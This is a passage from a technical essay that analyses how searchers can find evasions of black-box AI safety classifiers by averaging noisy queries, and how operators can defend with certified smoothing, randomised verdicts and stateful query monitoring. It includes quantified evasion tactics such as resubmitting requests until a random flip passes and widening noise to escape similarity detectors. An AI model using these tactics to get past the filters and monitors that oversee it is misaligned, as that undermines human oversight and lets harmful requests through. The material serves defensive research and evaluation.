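The average over deletions has a maximum slope, just as the Gaussian one does. Suppose two texts differ in one word. If the noise deletes that word from both, the remaining copies are identical and get the same verdict. The texts can get different verdicts only when the word survives, so their pass rates differ by at most s. If they differ in r words, all r disappear with probability (1 − s)^r, and the pass rates differ by at most

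1 − (1 − s)^r.

At s = 0.1, replacing one word changes the pass rate by at most 0.1. If the pass rate is near one half, a searcher needs about 200 queries per text to detect a difference of that size. At s = 0.01, the change is at most 0.01, and detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 20,000 queries per text.

An operator can turn the same limit into a guarantee by returning the majority verdict over noisy copies. If the classifier blocks a share q of the copies of x, the majority still blocks after r replacements as long as

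(1 − s)^r > 3/2 − q.

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) proves essentially this for any mixture of r replaced, inserted and deleted words, a total known as the edit distance. Even if the classifier blocks every copy, the guarantee holds only if (1 − s)^r is at least one half. A guarantee against one edit therefore requires deleting at least half the words, and a guarantee against six requires deleting about 89 per cent.

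Their experiments compared an ordinary classifier with a majority vote by a classifier trained on texts with deleted words:

| Task | Average words | Words deleted | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Median guaranteed edits | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
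| Unreliable news | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

On spam, the vote is almost as accurate as the classifier given the full message, even though only about 23 of an average message's 228 words remain. Signs that a message is spam are apparently spread throughout it. Accuracy was much lower on reviews of the same length, and Huang and colleagues suggest that a single word such as "not" can decide whether a review is favourable.

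The largest guarantees are for long inputs. In the malware study, a vote over copies of each file with bytes deleted classified 91 per cent of files correctly, with a guarantee that no 128 edits could change the result. This took on the order of 1,000 model runs per file. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) increases the deletion rate with the length of the text, which raised the average guaranteed distance by more than 50 per cent. For example, a rule that keeps about 22 words of any long text deletes 90 per cent of a 220-word message and 97.8 per cent of a 1,000-word one. For the longer text, deleting 97.8 per cent instead of 90 per cent raises the largest possible guarantee from 6 replaced words to 31.

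Short requests have little text to delete. The harmful prompts in one widely used test set average about 16 tokens. Deleting 90 per cent of tokens at random would leave fewer than two on average, and almost one copy in five would be empty.

Smoothing by word substitution gives a different kind of guarantee. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces words at random and certifies that no exchange of synonyms can change the verdict. *CluCERT* (2025) masks words and fills the gaps with similar ones. The altered texts are more likely to make sense, but a guarantee that covers only substitutions no longer holds if someone inserts a word.

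None of these distances measures meaning. Adding one "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a faithful paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original. The AdaptDel paper calls edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

### A guarantee without a majority

One reason not to use a majority vote for safety filters is that attackers want harmful prompts to look safe and have little interest in the reverse, so a filter can treat the two verdicts differently. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which removes tokens from a prompt in many ways, runs a filter on every shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter blocks any of them.

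Erase-and-check runs a filter on a prompt and on each version left after erasing 1 to 20 tokens from the end, and blocks the prompt if the filter blocks any of them. If someone disguises a harmful prompt by appending up to 20 tokens, one of these versions is the original prompt. Erase-and-check therefore blocks the disguised prompt whenever the filter blocks the original, whatever the added tokens are, so its guaranteed detection rate is the filter's detection rate on undisguised harmful prompts. That rate was 92 per cent with Llama 2 as the filter and 100 per cent with DistilBERT, a smaller model trained for the task. Erase-and-check correctly allowed 97 per cent of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98 per cent with DistilBERT.

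A majority vote over the same shortened prompts could guarantee detection against at most 10 added tokens, and usually fewer, because most shortened versions of a harmful prompt may be harmless. Erase-and-check needs to find only one harmful version. But if the added tokens can be scattered anywhere, it has to try every combination of erasures, which means 10,701 versions for a 40-token prompt with up to 3 tokens erased. Erase-and-check also gives no guarantee against rewording, since erasing tokens from a paraphrase doesn't restore the original.

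Kumar and colleagues had to decide how the filter should treat fragments. They trained DistilBERT with shortened safe prompts as additional safe examples, but left out shortened harmful prompts because these might no longer be harmful. They instructed Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a request was too short and incomplete. Both choices are sensible, but they create a serious difficulty for anyone searching with noise.

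### When noise destroys the meaning

Suppose a harmful request contains 20 essential tokens, and losing any one makes the text useless for causing harm. If each token survives with probability 0.9, all 20 survive with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. A perfect classifier blocks those copies and allows the other 88 per cent. Its smoothed verdict is 0.88, although it makes no mistakes and its target set is empty.

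From the classifier's verdicts alone, the searcher can estimate only E[f(z)], the probability that a noisy copy is allowed. Evidence of the target set requires E[f(z)h(z)], the probability that the copy is allowed with its harmful meaning intact, where h(z) is 1 if the copy is still harmful and 0 if it isn't.

The two can point to different inputs. In the following example, each token again survives with probability 0.9:

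| Request | Essential tokens | Intact copies the classifier wrongly allows | Copies allowed | Copies allowed with meaning intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | none | 87.84% | 0 |
| B | 20 | 5% | 88.45% | 0.61% |
| C | 40 | none | 98.52% | 0 |

Only request B is near a mistake, but a searcher who follows the pass rate chooses C, which passes more often because its meaning is easier to destroy. Even telling B from A by their pass rates takes about 23,000 queries for each. The searcher could instead have a person or another model judge the allowed copies. About one copy of B in 165 is a real mistake, so finding each mistake requires judging about 145 allowed copies.

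So a smoothed verdict can have a clear slope that leads away from the target set. Heavy noise makes this worse. If each token survives with probability 0.1, the rate used for spam, the chance that all 20 essential tokens remain is 1 in 10²⁰. A continuation that starts at this rate initially averages almost entirely over harmless fragments, which can lead the path away from the target set, much as the wide harmless interval did in the two-interval example. Independently drawn random words, which the theorem for product distributions covers, are also mostly nonsense.

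With lighter noise, at a token survival rate of 0.99, all 20 tokens remain in 82 per cent of copies, but most copies then differ from the original only in words that don't matter, or not at all.

The example is deliberately harsh, because language is redundant and people can often understand a sentence with words missing. If the request stays harmful as long as any 18 of its 20 tokens survive, the share of copies that are still harmful at a survival rate of 0.9 rises from 12 to 68 per cent. How much noise a harmful request can withstand has to be measured, and it probably varies a lot between a general question and a precise set of instructions.

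Experiments on SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the results, suggest that even light noise reduces a model's accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that altering 5 per cent of characters lowered Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent. The questions were harmless, so the drop reflects how much harder the altered text was to use.

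In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) altered only the strings that attackers had added to harmful prompts, which separates the effect of disrupting those strings from the effect of garbling the request itself. The original guarantee for SmoothLLM assumed that an attack always fails once enough characters have changed, but they found that attack success declined gradually. In one test on Llama 2, their fitted curve fell from about 30 per cent with no changes to 4 per cent after six, and levelled off near 1 per cent. This supports the idea that yes-or-no outcomes on text can change smoothly under character noise, at least on average. However, they measured whether a language model complied, not whether a separate classifier blocked the prompt, and both models they tested are now old and small.

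### Rewording as noise

A language model can also add noise by rewording the text at random. If every rewording kept the meaning, h(z) would always be 1 for a harmful request, and the two averages would be equal. A change in the pass rate would then reflect how the classifier handles wording, and every reworded harmful request it allowed would be a mistake.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) used this kind of average as a defence. It reported a better balance between resisting attacks and answering ordinary requests than the other defences it tested. However, rewording lacks an exact noise scale. The guarantee for deletion depends on knowing how often two texts produce the same noisy copy, and nobody can calculate that for two texts reworded by a language model.

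Paraphrases also do not always keep the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos found that paraphrasing often reversed confident "unsafe" verdicts, but they used a small language model to check the paraphrases. On a benchmark of human similarity ratings, only 64 per cent of the sentence pairs that the checker accepted were similar enough by their standard. Accepting only its most confident answers raised this to 92 per cent, but the checker then identified fewer than 7 per cent of the similar pairs. If 8 per cent of accepted paraphrases change the meaning, a set of ten has a 57 per cent chance of containing at least one that does. Some of the reversals may therefore have been correct, but others were clearly wrong. For example, one guard gave two polite refusals safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41.

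*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) provides better evidence that verdicts vary systematically with wording. Karne took 647 harmful requests, wrote each at three levels of explicitness, and had language models and people check that the intent stayed the same. Every monitor flagged more requests as the wording became more explicit.

This trend is an average over 647 requests, though, and the slope for any single request could be quite different. The average would still rise gradually if each request had a sharp threshold at a different level of explicitness. Three levels are also too few to tell whether a verdict changes once or flips back and forth.

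Rewording is a more relevant model of noise for a smoothed search than deletion or substitution, because it keeps the search among texts that could be harmful. Exact theorems exist for deletion and substitution, but they describe stability under edits and don't address what the edited text means. The evidence for smoothness under rewording is recent and indirect. A direct test would take individual harmful requests and measure what share of checked paraphrases pass the classifier, and how that share changes as the wording moves further from the original.

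Operators can also change the slope by training the guard. Karne trained one guard on all three versions of harmful requests and matching harmless ones. Its detection rate on the harmful requests that the protected model would have answered rose from 24 to 89 per cent. Pinneri and Louizos found that training guards to match the mean score of a set of paraphrases made the verdicts more consistent, but partly by pushing scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. A more cautious target than the mean avoided this loss.

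### Evidence from deployed safeguards

In 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* reported evading leading deployed safeguards with only a single bit of feedback per query.

Withholding the score was not enough to protect those safeguards, even though systems of this kind had withstood thousands of hours of expert and automated testing. The result also means that a search can overcome the loss of meaning, since an evasion counted as a success only if something harmful remained in the exchange.

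The result doesn't extend to every classifier. A successful search proves only that the classifiers it succeeded against were searchable at the time, with the access and number of queries the researchers had. The classifier with one random mistake and the one that accepts only signed inputs are impractical, but they are still as hard to search as before. The result also can't establish which features of the safeguards made them searchable, or whether a differently trained classifier would share those features. The searches also triggered relatively many flags, which an operator who monitors queries together might notice.

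## Do randomised verdicts stop the averaging?

An operator who already hides the score can also make the verdict unpredictable, most simply by flipping some verdicts at random. The operator could instead add noise to each input before classifying it, or calculate the random numbers from the input and a secret key, so that the same input always gets the same answer. All three methods make a single verdict less reliable, but a smoothed search averages many verdicts, which removes random errors.

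### Flipping the verdict

Suppose the operator flips each verdict with probability η, independently every time. A noisy copy that should pass now passes with probability 1 − η, and one that should fail passes with probability η. The searcher therefore measures a pass rate of

η + (1 − 2η)f_σ(x).

The constant term η is the same everywhere, so it adds no slope. The flips multiply the slope by 1 − 2η, a factor that also appears in the analysis in *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021). When about half of the noisy copies pass, flips hardly change the sampling error, so the searcher needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many queries to measure the smaller slope with the same relative precision. This is 1.2 times as many at η = 5 per cent, 4 times at 25 per cent and 100 times at 45 per cent. At 50 per cent the verdict gives no information to the searcher or anyone else.

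Flips have a much larger effect when genuine passes are rare. For a flat boundary at distance d, the number of queries for one usable gradient becomes

N = n·p′/((1 − 2η)²φ(d/σ)²),

where p′ is the pass rate with flips and n is the number of values in the input.

| d/σ | No flips | 1% flips | 5% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7n | 2.9n | 4.1n |
| 3 | 69n | 600n | 3,200n |
| 5 | 130,000n | 4.7 billion n | 28 billion n |

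At d/σ = 3 with 5 per cent flips, there are about 39 false passes for every genuine one. The table assumes that the searcher accepts every answer without checking it. Because each answer is flipped or not at random, independently of the others, repeating a query gives independent evidence. If the searcher counts only copies that pass three times in a row, it needs about 94n queries in this case instead of 3,200n.

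Flipping verdicts only from "allowed" to "blocked" avoids false passes but gives almost no protection. It shrinks every pass rate in the same proportion, so it raises the number of queries by a factor of only 1/(1 − η), or 1.05 at a flip rate of 5 per cent. The protection comes from false passes, which hide the genuine ones, but on a safety classifier a false pass can let a harmful request through.

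Someone with a harmful request may not need a slope, because they can resubmit the same request until a flip lets it through. If 5 per cent of verdicts are flipped, this takes 20 tries on average, however good the classifier is. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "nag factor", after research on children who keep asking for something until they get it. If a classifier labels an input correctly with probability p on each try, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ, which is 36 per cent for p = 0.95 and N = 20.

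The classifier with one random mistake among 2¹⁰⁰ strings was practically impossible to search. If each verdict had a 5 per cent chance of being flipped, drawn afresh for every query, an attacker could get any harmful string allowed by submitting it about 20 times, unless the operator noticed the repeats. Fresh random flips therefore make every classifier searchable, and resubmitting a string is much simpler than smoothing.

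### Adding noise to the input

Now suppose the operator adds Gaussian noise of scale ν to each input and returns the verdict on the result. The searcher's noise and the operator's noise add up to Gaussian noise of scale

√(σ² + ν²),

so the searcher measures the smoothed verdict at this larger scale. In the one-number example, with σ = 2 and ν = 1.5, the combined scale is 2.5. The pass rate at x = 1 rises from 16 to 21 per cent, and the slope falls only from 0.121 to 0.116. The operator has done some of the smoothing for the searcher.

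Because the searcher doesn't know which noise the operator added, estimating a gradient at the combined scale takes 1 + ν²/σ² times as many queries. If the boundary is flat and ν = σ = d, one gradient takes about 5.0n queries instead of 2.7n. If the boundary is at 3σ and ν = σ, the number of queries falls from 69n to 19n because more copies reach the boundary.

Input noise is more of an obstacle at the end of the search. Continuation can reduce σ to zero, but the total noise never falls below ν. In the two-interval example, the target runs from 3 to 3.2. With ν = 1, an input at 3.1 passes only 8 per cent of the time, even if the searcher adds no noise. Repeating the query estimates that 8 per cent more accurately but doesn't reveal the verdict the classifier would give without noise. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, illustrate the difference between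 a noisy average and the noiseless value with the sum of the squares of 150,528 values. The sum is 0 when every value is 0, but it averages about 15 with noise of scale 0.01.

The searcher can therefore still see broad mistakes but has difficulty resolving details much finer than ν. A majority vote over many noisy copies would block 3.1 almost every time, but *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) points out that voting also gives the searcher steadier answers.

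Adding noise to the input is safer than randomly flipping the verdict when a harmful input is deep inside the blocked region. At a distance of 5ν from a flat boundary, an input passes about 3 times in 10 million, so resubmitting it is very unlikely to work. Resubmitting is much more likely to work closer to the boundary.

### What happened on images

Light input noise defeated most of the searches in use in 2021. Byun and colleagues tested three label-only methods on an ImageNet classifier. Without a defence, the methods succeeded on 72 to 99.6 per cent of images within 20,000 queries. Adding noise of scale 0.01 to brightness values, which ranged from 0 to 1, reduced this to between 7 and 8 per cent. The noise lowered the classifier's accuracy from 76.13 to 75.47 per cent, and twice as much noise lowered it to 73.91 per cent.

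The noise affected searches much more than ordinary use because many search queries fall close to the boundary. In tests on CIFAR-10, noise of scale 0.01 changed about a quarter of the verdicts during a search and 2 per cent of those on ordinary images.

Byun and colleagues also tried repeating each query and taking the most common answer. With a limit of 10,000 queries in total, asking five times lowered one method's success rate from 22.7 to 18.2 per cent, because the search could take fewer steps. With 200,000 queries, asking 20 times raised it from 31.0 to 46.6 per cent. The second result matters more against a searcher who can make that many queries, though the paper emphasises the first.

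Qin and colleagues mainly studied searches that can see the classifier's scores. They found that the protection depends on the ratio of the operator's noise to the searcher's, as the factor 1 + ν²/σ² also suggests. When both noise levels were 0.01, one standard search almost never failed. Operator noise of ν = 0.02 lowered accuracy from 96.6 to 93.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9 to 73.0 per cent on ImageNet. After further training on noisy images, the CIFAR-10 classifier was 92.4 per cent accurate with noise of 0.05.

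They also argue that averaging repeated answers has only a limited effect, based on a theorem that gives an upper bound on the search's error. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) object that a defence needs a lower bound, since the search's actual error can be far below a high upper bound.

The early results depended heavily on searches designed for exact answers. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that flipping one answer in 20 defeated a standard label-only method, but that a method designed for noisy answers overcame both the flips and several published randomised defences by using more queries. Byun and colleagues' low success rates are therefore good evidence about the methods they tested, but only weakly indicate what an adaptive searcher could do.

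### The same answer every time

An operator can prevent averaging over repeated queries by making the random numbers depend only on the input and a secret key, so that the same input always gets the same answer. *ADS-C* (2026), which describes a defence against copying a classifier from its outputs, fixes its randomness this way because repeated queries can undo any defence that draws new random numbers each time.

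A smoothed search doesn't have to repeat an input, though. It averages over different noisy copies, and each copy gets its own keyed flip. These flips average out just as fresh ones do, and the searcher needs about 4 times as many queries as without flips at a flip rate of η = 25 per cent when half of the copies pass. Keyed input noise can't prevent this averaging either, because the average over many noisy copies is still the smoothed verdict at scale √(σ² + ν²).

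The key does stop the searcher from checking a rare pass by repeating the query. The searcher can still query close neighbours, most of which will also pass if the original pass came from a broad accepted region. If it came from an isolated classifier mistake, most neighbours will fail, just as they would after a random flip. The searcher therefore can't tell isolated mistakes from flips, but smoothing had little chance of finding those mistakes anyway.

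Keyed flips also create new mistakes. At a flip rate of 5 per cent, the classifier permanently allows one harmful input in 20. *ADS-C* acknowledges this weakness in its own defence, where the same flipped inputs always stay flipped. These mistakes are scattered like the members of a hash-like set, so they give a searcher no slope to follow, but they are common enough to find without one. Each rewording of a harmful request gets a new draw, so an attacker needs 20 versions on average to get one through. That version will keep working, whereas a request that passed because of a fresh flip will probably fail next time.

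Using the same noise for every input avoids these scattered mistakes but does not protect against a search. If the operator always adds the same list of numbers c, the classifier returns f(x + c). This moves the whole accepted region by a fixed amount without changing its shape.

Lucas and colleagues tested fixed noise with a majority vote over several noisy copies. Resubmitting an input weakened the randomised version but not the fixed one. Against attackers with full access to the network, the two were about equally robust once the vote used around five copies, so the protection came from combining copies, not from unpredictability. Fixing the noise weakened another defence, which uses an image-generating model to clean each input. That defence resisted 67 per cent of attacks with one fixed noise pattern and 88 per cent with fresh noise, although alternating between three patterns closed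 the gap.

Privacy research shows that fixed noise can leak information if it depends on the data it is meant to protect. Diffix, a system for answering statistical questions about private records, uses what *Diffix-Birch* (2018) calls "sticky" noise, so that repeating a question doesn't average the noise away. But some of this noise depended on which people's records matched the question. Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, used that dependence to infer private facts about individuals. A safety classifier's operator can avoid this leak by computing the noise only from the input and an independent key.

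### Defences that distort the score

Several defences published in 2026 leave the verdict alone and falsify the score. They are for services that have to return one.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies a network's logits, the raw numbers it converts into probabilities, by a new random positive number for each query. In the one-number example, the harm score at x = 1 is 0.881. Multiplying the logit by 0.5 changes the score to 0.731, and multiplying by 10 changes it to almost exactly 1. The scores can then rank two nearby inputs in the wrong order. On one CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the success rate of a leading score-based search from 100 to 43 per cent without reducing the network's accuracy.

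Attackers can still average out random scaling, so other defences use fixed distortions. Fu and colleagues use a broken, staircase-like rule that sometimes makes an input closer to the boundary appear farther away. With this defence, one ImageNet network still classified 60.9 per cent of images correctly under the most successful of four search tactics, compared with 1.6 per cent under the standard tactic without a defence. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that calculates false scores whose slope points away from the true one. In one test limited to 1,000 queries, it cut the search's success rate from 88 to 4 per cent.

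Distorting the scores doesn't affect a hard-label search. At x = 1 the verdict is "blocked" whether the score is 0.731, 0.881 or 1, so the smoothed verdict and its slope stay the same. Dashtbani and colleagues say their defence is ineffective against label-only searches, and Fu and colleagues say theirs "neither helps nor harms". A searcher who sees distorted scores can ignore them and use the labels, so distorting scores can't protect a classifier better than hiding them.

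Results on input noise also don't carry over directly from scores to labels. A little noise usually changes a score slightly, but a verdict either flips or stays the same. Qin and colleagues' theorems assume that the output changes gradually with the input, which a hard label doesn't do.

### What ordinary users pay

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and its classifier judges all of them correctly. If the service flipped 5 per cent of verdicts at random, it would block 49,950 harmless requests and allow 50 harmful ones, even if nobody was trying to evade it. A searcher near the boundary would need about 1.2 times as many queries as without the flips. If the service flipped 45 per cent, the searcher would need 100 times as many, but the service would block almost half of its harmless requests and allow 450 harmful ones.

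Input noise lowers accuracy less, at least on images. Fu and colleagues found that it changed between 1.4 and 4.3 per cent of the correct labels on three ImageNet networks, depending on the network and the amount of noise. Those labels are types of object, so the figures don't show how many harmful inputs a noisy safety classifier would allow.

Randomising the input could reduce accuracy much more on text, because the classifier would judge a damaged copy of the request while the language model received the original. If the operator deleted a tenth of the tokens at random, a classifier that judged every copy correctly would still allow the earlier harmful request with 20 essential tokens 88 per cent of the time, because that share of copies would lose at least one essential token and become harmless. The operator could train the classifier to block these fragments too, but many of them could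 just as easily have come from harmless requests.

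## Can the operator make the queries too visible or too expensive?

An operator can make a search difficult while still returning accurate verdicts by examining queries together. Averaging requires thousands of variations on one input, and where accepted inputs are rare, the classifier blocks nearly all of those variations. The operator can look for this pattern because ordinary users seldom produce it.

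### A trail of blocked queries

If a share p of noisy copies pass, the searcher collects (1 − p)/p blocked queries on average for each allowed one. That is 1 when half the copies pass, 99 when one in a hundred does, and almost a million when one in a million does. The number of blocked queries behind a whole gradient follows from the earlier count. For a flat boundary at distance d, noise of scale σ and inputs of n values, it is

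n·p(1 − p)/φ(d/σ)².

The table gives the results for n = 10,000. Its last column assumes that the operator closes an account at its tenth blocked query.

| d/σ | Blocked queries per allowed one | Blocked queries for one gradient | Accounts used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 23,000 | 2,300 |
| 3 | 740 | 690,000 | 69,000 |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 1.3 billion | 130 million |

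Moving closer to the boundary reduces the number of blocked queries. But even at the boundary, estimating one gradient takes about 31,000 queries, and the classifier blocks half of them.

The accounts can cost far more than the queries. Suppose a query costs a tenth of a cent and a new account costs $2. At d/σ = 1, one gradient costs $27 in queries and about $4,600 in accounts. At d/σ = 3, it costs about $690 in queries and $137,000 in accounts. If accounts are free, the limit adds little to the cost, so operators have a reason to link accounts by their queries.

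### Linking the queries

Stateful monitoring evaluates each query together with earlier ones. It needs a store of past queries, a measure of similarity, a threshold and a response when a query crosses that threshold. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built an early version for an image classifier that returned only labels. A neural network turned each image into 256 numbers, placing similar-looking images close together. The detector measured the average distance from a new query to the 50 most similar ones from the same user, and closed the account if that distance fell below a threshold. They set the threshold to flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary images.

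They then ran Ilyas and colleagues' label-only search, which averages over noisy copies. It always succeeded, but on average it took 325,200 queries and set off the detector 6,377 times. That is one detection for every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate because the detector needed 50 stored neighbours and emptied its store after each detection. Of the searches they adapted to hide their queries, the most effective still set off the detector 97 times on average, so it would have used up about 97 accounts.

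The searcher could stay on one account by waiting for old queries to expire from the store. If the operator kept queries for 100 hours, waiting that long after each of 97 detections would take more than a year. At the rate limit of Google's image service, one user could send at most 10.8 million queries in 100 hours, and storing their encodings would have cost only $0.14 a month in 2019.

Closing an account also shows the searcher that a recent query resembled earlier ones. Chen and colleagues suggest closing accounts only at certain query counts, each 10 per cent higher than the last. The searcher then can't tell which query caused the closure, and gets at most 10 per cent more queries from each account.

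*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares queries from all users, so opening new accounts doesn't protect an attacker. It rounds an image's pixel values, cuts the image into short overlapping strips, and converts each strip into a code that nobody can feasibly reverse. It keeps 50 of these codes as the image's fingerprint and flags the image if it shares enough codes with an earlier image. Fingerprints make the comparison practical, since comparing one large image directly with a million others took 23 minutes.

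Blacklight detected four of the five tested search methods within two to six queries. The fifth started from an image that already had the wanted label, and Blacklight detected it in under 40 queries on average. Li, Shan and colleagues chose to reject flagged queries rather than ban accounts, because a rejected query does little harm to a user flagged by mistake. But rejection works only if the detector catches most of a search's queries, whereas a single detection is enough for a ban. In their tests, rejection reduced the success rate of the standard searches to zero.

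Both systems rely on the searcher wanting an altered image that still looks like the original, which makes many of the queries similar. They offer no protection against a searcher who will accept any misclassified image, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, submitting ordinary images soon produces one.

### Wider noise is harder to link

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) studies how the searcher's choice of noise affects detection. In its toy model, the detector rounds each value of an input to the nearest whole number and flags a query whose rounded values all match those of an earlier query. Ordinary inputs are well spread out, which favours the defender.

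Suppose the searcher submits an input x and then a noisy copy of it. The noise is least likely to push x out of its bins if every value starts in the middle of one. A value then stays in its bin if the noise moves it by less than 0.5, which happens with probability 2Φ(1/(2σ)) − 1. The detector recognises the copy only if all n values stay where they were. With no false alarms, its detection rate is therefore at most

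c = (2Φ(1/(2σ)) − 1)ⁿ.

If the operator tolerates a false-alarm rate of α, the ceiling rises to 1 − (1 − c)(1 − α).

| Noise scale σ | Ceiling with no false alarms | Ceiling with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 0.2 | 28.7% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.004% | 10.0% |

These figures are for n = 100. They differ from the results of the paper's printed formula, which contains a mistake. A copy escapes detection when at least one value leaves its bin, but the formula uses the chance that every value leaves. With that formula, the ceiling would be almost 100 per cent for all three noise scales, and the trade-off would disappear.

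A 29 per cent ceiling for each copy is still a serious obstacle to a searcher who needs many copies. With n = 100 and d/σ = 1, one gradient takes about 270 queries, and a detector working at its ceiling would flag nearly 80 of them. At σ = 0.3, the chance that it would flag any of the queries is about 1 per cent.

The toy detector is fragile because changing a single value breaks the match, while Blacklight accepts partial matches. Hooda and colleagues therefore also tested Blacklight and another image detector, PIHA, using up to a million ordinary images to measure false alarms. With both detectors, catching more of the noisy copies meant flagging more ordinary images, and wider noise made this trade-off worse.

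Directions estimated with wider noise were also less effective at pushing the image towards an error. A searcher who widens the noise to make the copies harder to link therefore has to accept poorer directions.

Continuation still faces this choice, even though it changes the noise scale during the search. Its early stages use wide noise, which makes the copies hard to link, but if accepted inputs are rare, the classifier blocks nearly all of them. Its last stages use light noise to locate a narrow target, so more of the copies may pass, but they are almost identical. An operator who counts blocked queries and also checks all queries for similarity could notice the search in its early or late stages.

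### When ordinary requests look alike

Unrelated people rarely send an image classifier nearly identical photographs, but they often ask a language model for the same thing. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) gives the examples of hundreds of students asking about the same homework problems before a deadline and a company whose scripts send templated prompts from several accounts. For text, similarity alone is therefore weak evidence of a search, and a monitor also has to judge whether a group of similar requests is harmful.

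In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) designed a monitor that makes queries both too visible and too expensive. It is meant to catch attackers who split a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks and give them to AI agents through separate accounts. *Magnet* (2026) describes a similar problem across one user's sessions, and argues that monitors should track what the user has become able to do over time instead of trying to infer intent from each conversation.

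In Brown and colleagues' design, an ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request and its context into an embedding and adds it to the nearest cluster of earlier requests, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious members. If the new request has a high score, or if several moderately suspicious requests have built up in its cluster, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the new one. The language model is rarely needed, so about 99 per cent of requests take hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor.

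They hid simulated attacks among harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81 to 87 per cent of attacks and wrongly refused 2.4 to 3.1 per cent of the harmless ones. The ordinary monitor caught 75 per cent at a similar false-alarm rate. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8 per cent and the ordinary one 55 per cent, both at a false-alarm rate of 1.47 per cent.

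The improvement is moderate, and a false-alarm rate of 1.47 per cent means about 400 wrongful refusals in a test with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. Real traffic probably contains a much smaller share of attacks, and the advantage shrank as that share fell.

These experiments didn't include a smoothed search, but a later exercise is more relevant to one. Six people who fully understood how the monitor worked spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of it, making over 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. The monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks as well as divided tasks, because people reused variants of the same attack in different sessions and accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. A search that averages over rewordings would leave many such variants. However, *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't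 Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) reports that this type of defence stopped most existing automated searches but not searches adapted to it.

Khilar's study explains why no threshold can fully solve the problem. It covers model extraction, in which many accounts collect a model's answers to train a copy, rather than the search for a classifier's mistakes. But its main idea, the "benign-coordination barrier", applies more widely. A monitor can detect coordinated accounts only if they look more unusual than every group of ordinary users active that week.

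Suppose that in a fraction π of weeks, some ordinary group behaves exactly as the attackers would. A monitor will flag that group as often as it would flag the attackers. If its overall false-alarm rate is at most α, it can therefore catch the attackers at most α/π of the time. If α is 1 per cent and π is 20 per cent, it can catch them at most 5 per cent of the time.

If the attackers' behaviour differs even slightly from that of ordinary users, the monitor can accumulate evidence over time. The average number of weeks it needs is about

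ln(1/α)/D,

where D measures how strongly one week's data distinguish the two. For α = 1 per cent, this is about 9 weeks when D = 0.5 and 92 weeks when D = 0.05. Imitating ordinary users more closely therefore delays detection but doesn't prevent it, as long as some difference remains and the attack continues.

Khilar tested monitors on 17 weeks of real chatbot conversations that had not been used to design them. Three monitors caught simple extraction campaigns, spread over 50 accounts, in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent. In earlier tests, monitors that looked at one account at a time had caught almost none. But the attackers made up at least 14 per cent of the accounts in each test. When their share was 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no monitor that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. Fifty accounts among 100,000 would be only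 0.05 per cent.

The monitors also couldn't distinguish extraction from legitimate testing. When a harmless group worked through a standard set of maths questions from ten accounts, one monitor raised an alarm in 87 per cent of weeks, about as often as it did for extraction.

A smoothed search may be easier to detect than extraction. Its queries are variations on one request, whereas extraction uses thousands of different questions. The classifier also blocks many of the search's queries, while a model answers most extraction prompts. But these differences may not identify an attacker, because a safety researcher testing a classifier with paraphrases would also send many variations on blocked requests. Khilar's barrier therefore remains, though the numbers may not apply to smoothed search.

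### Warnings, suspensions and delays

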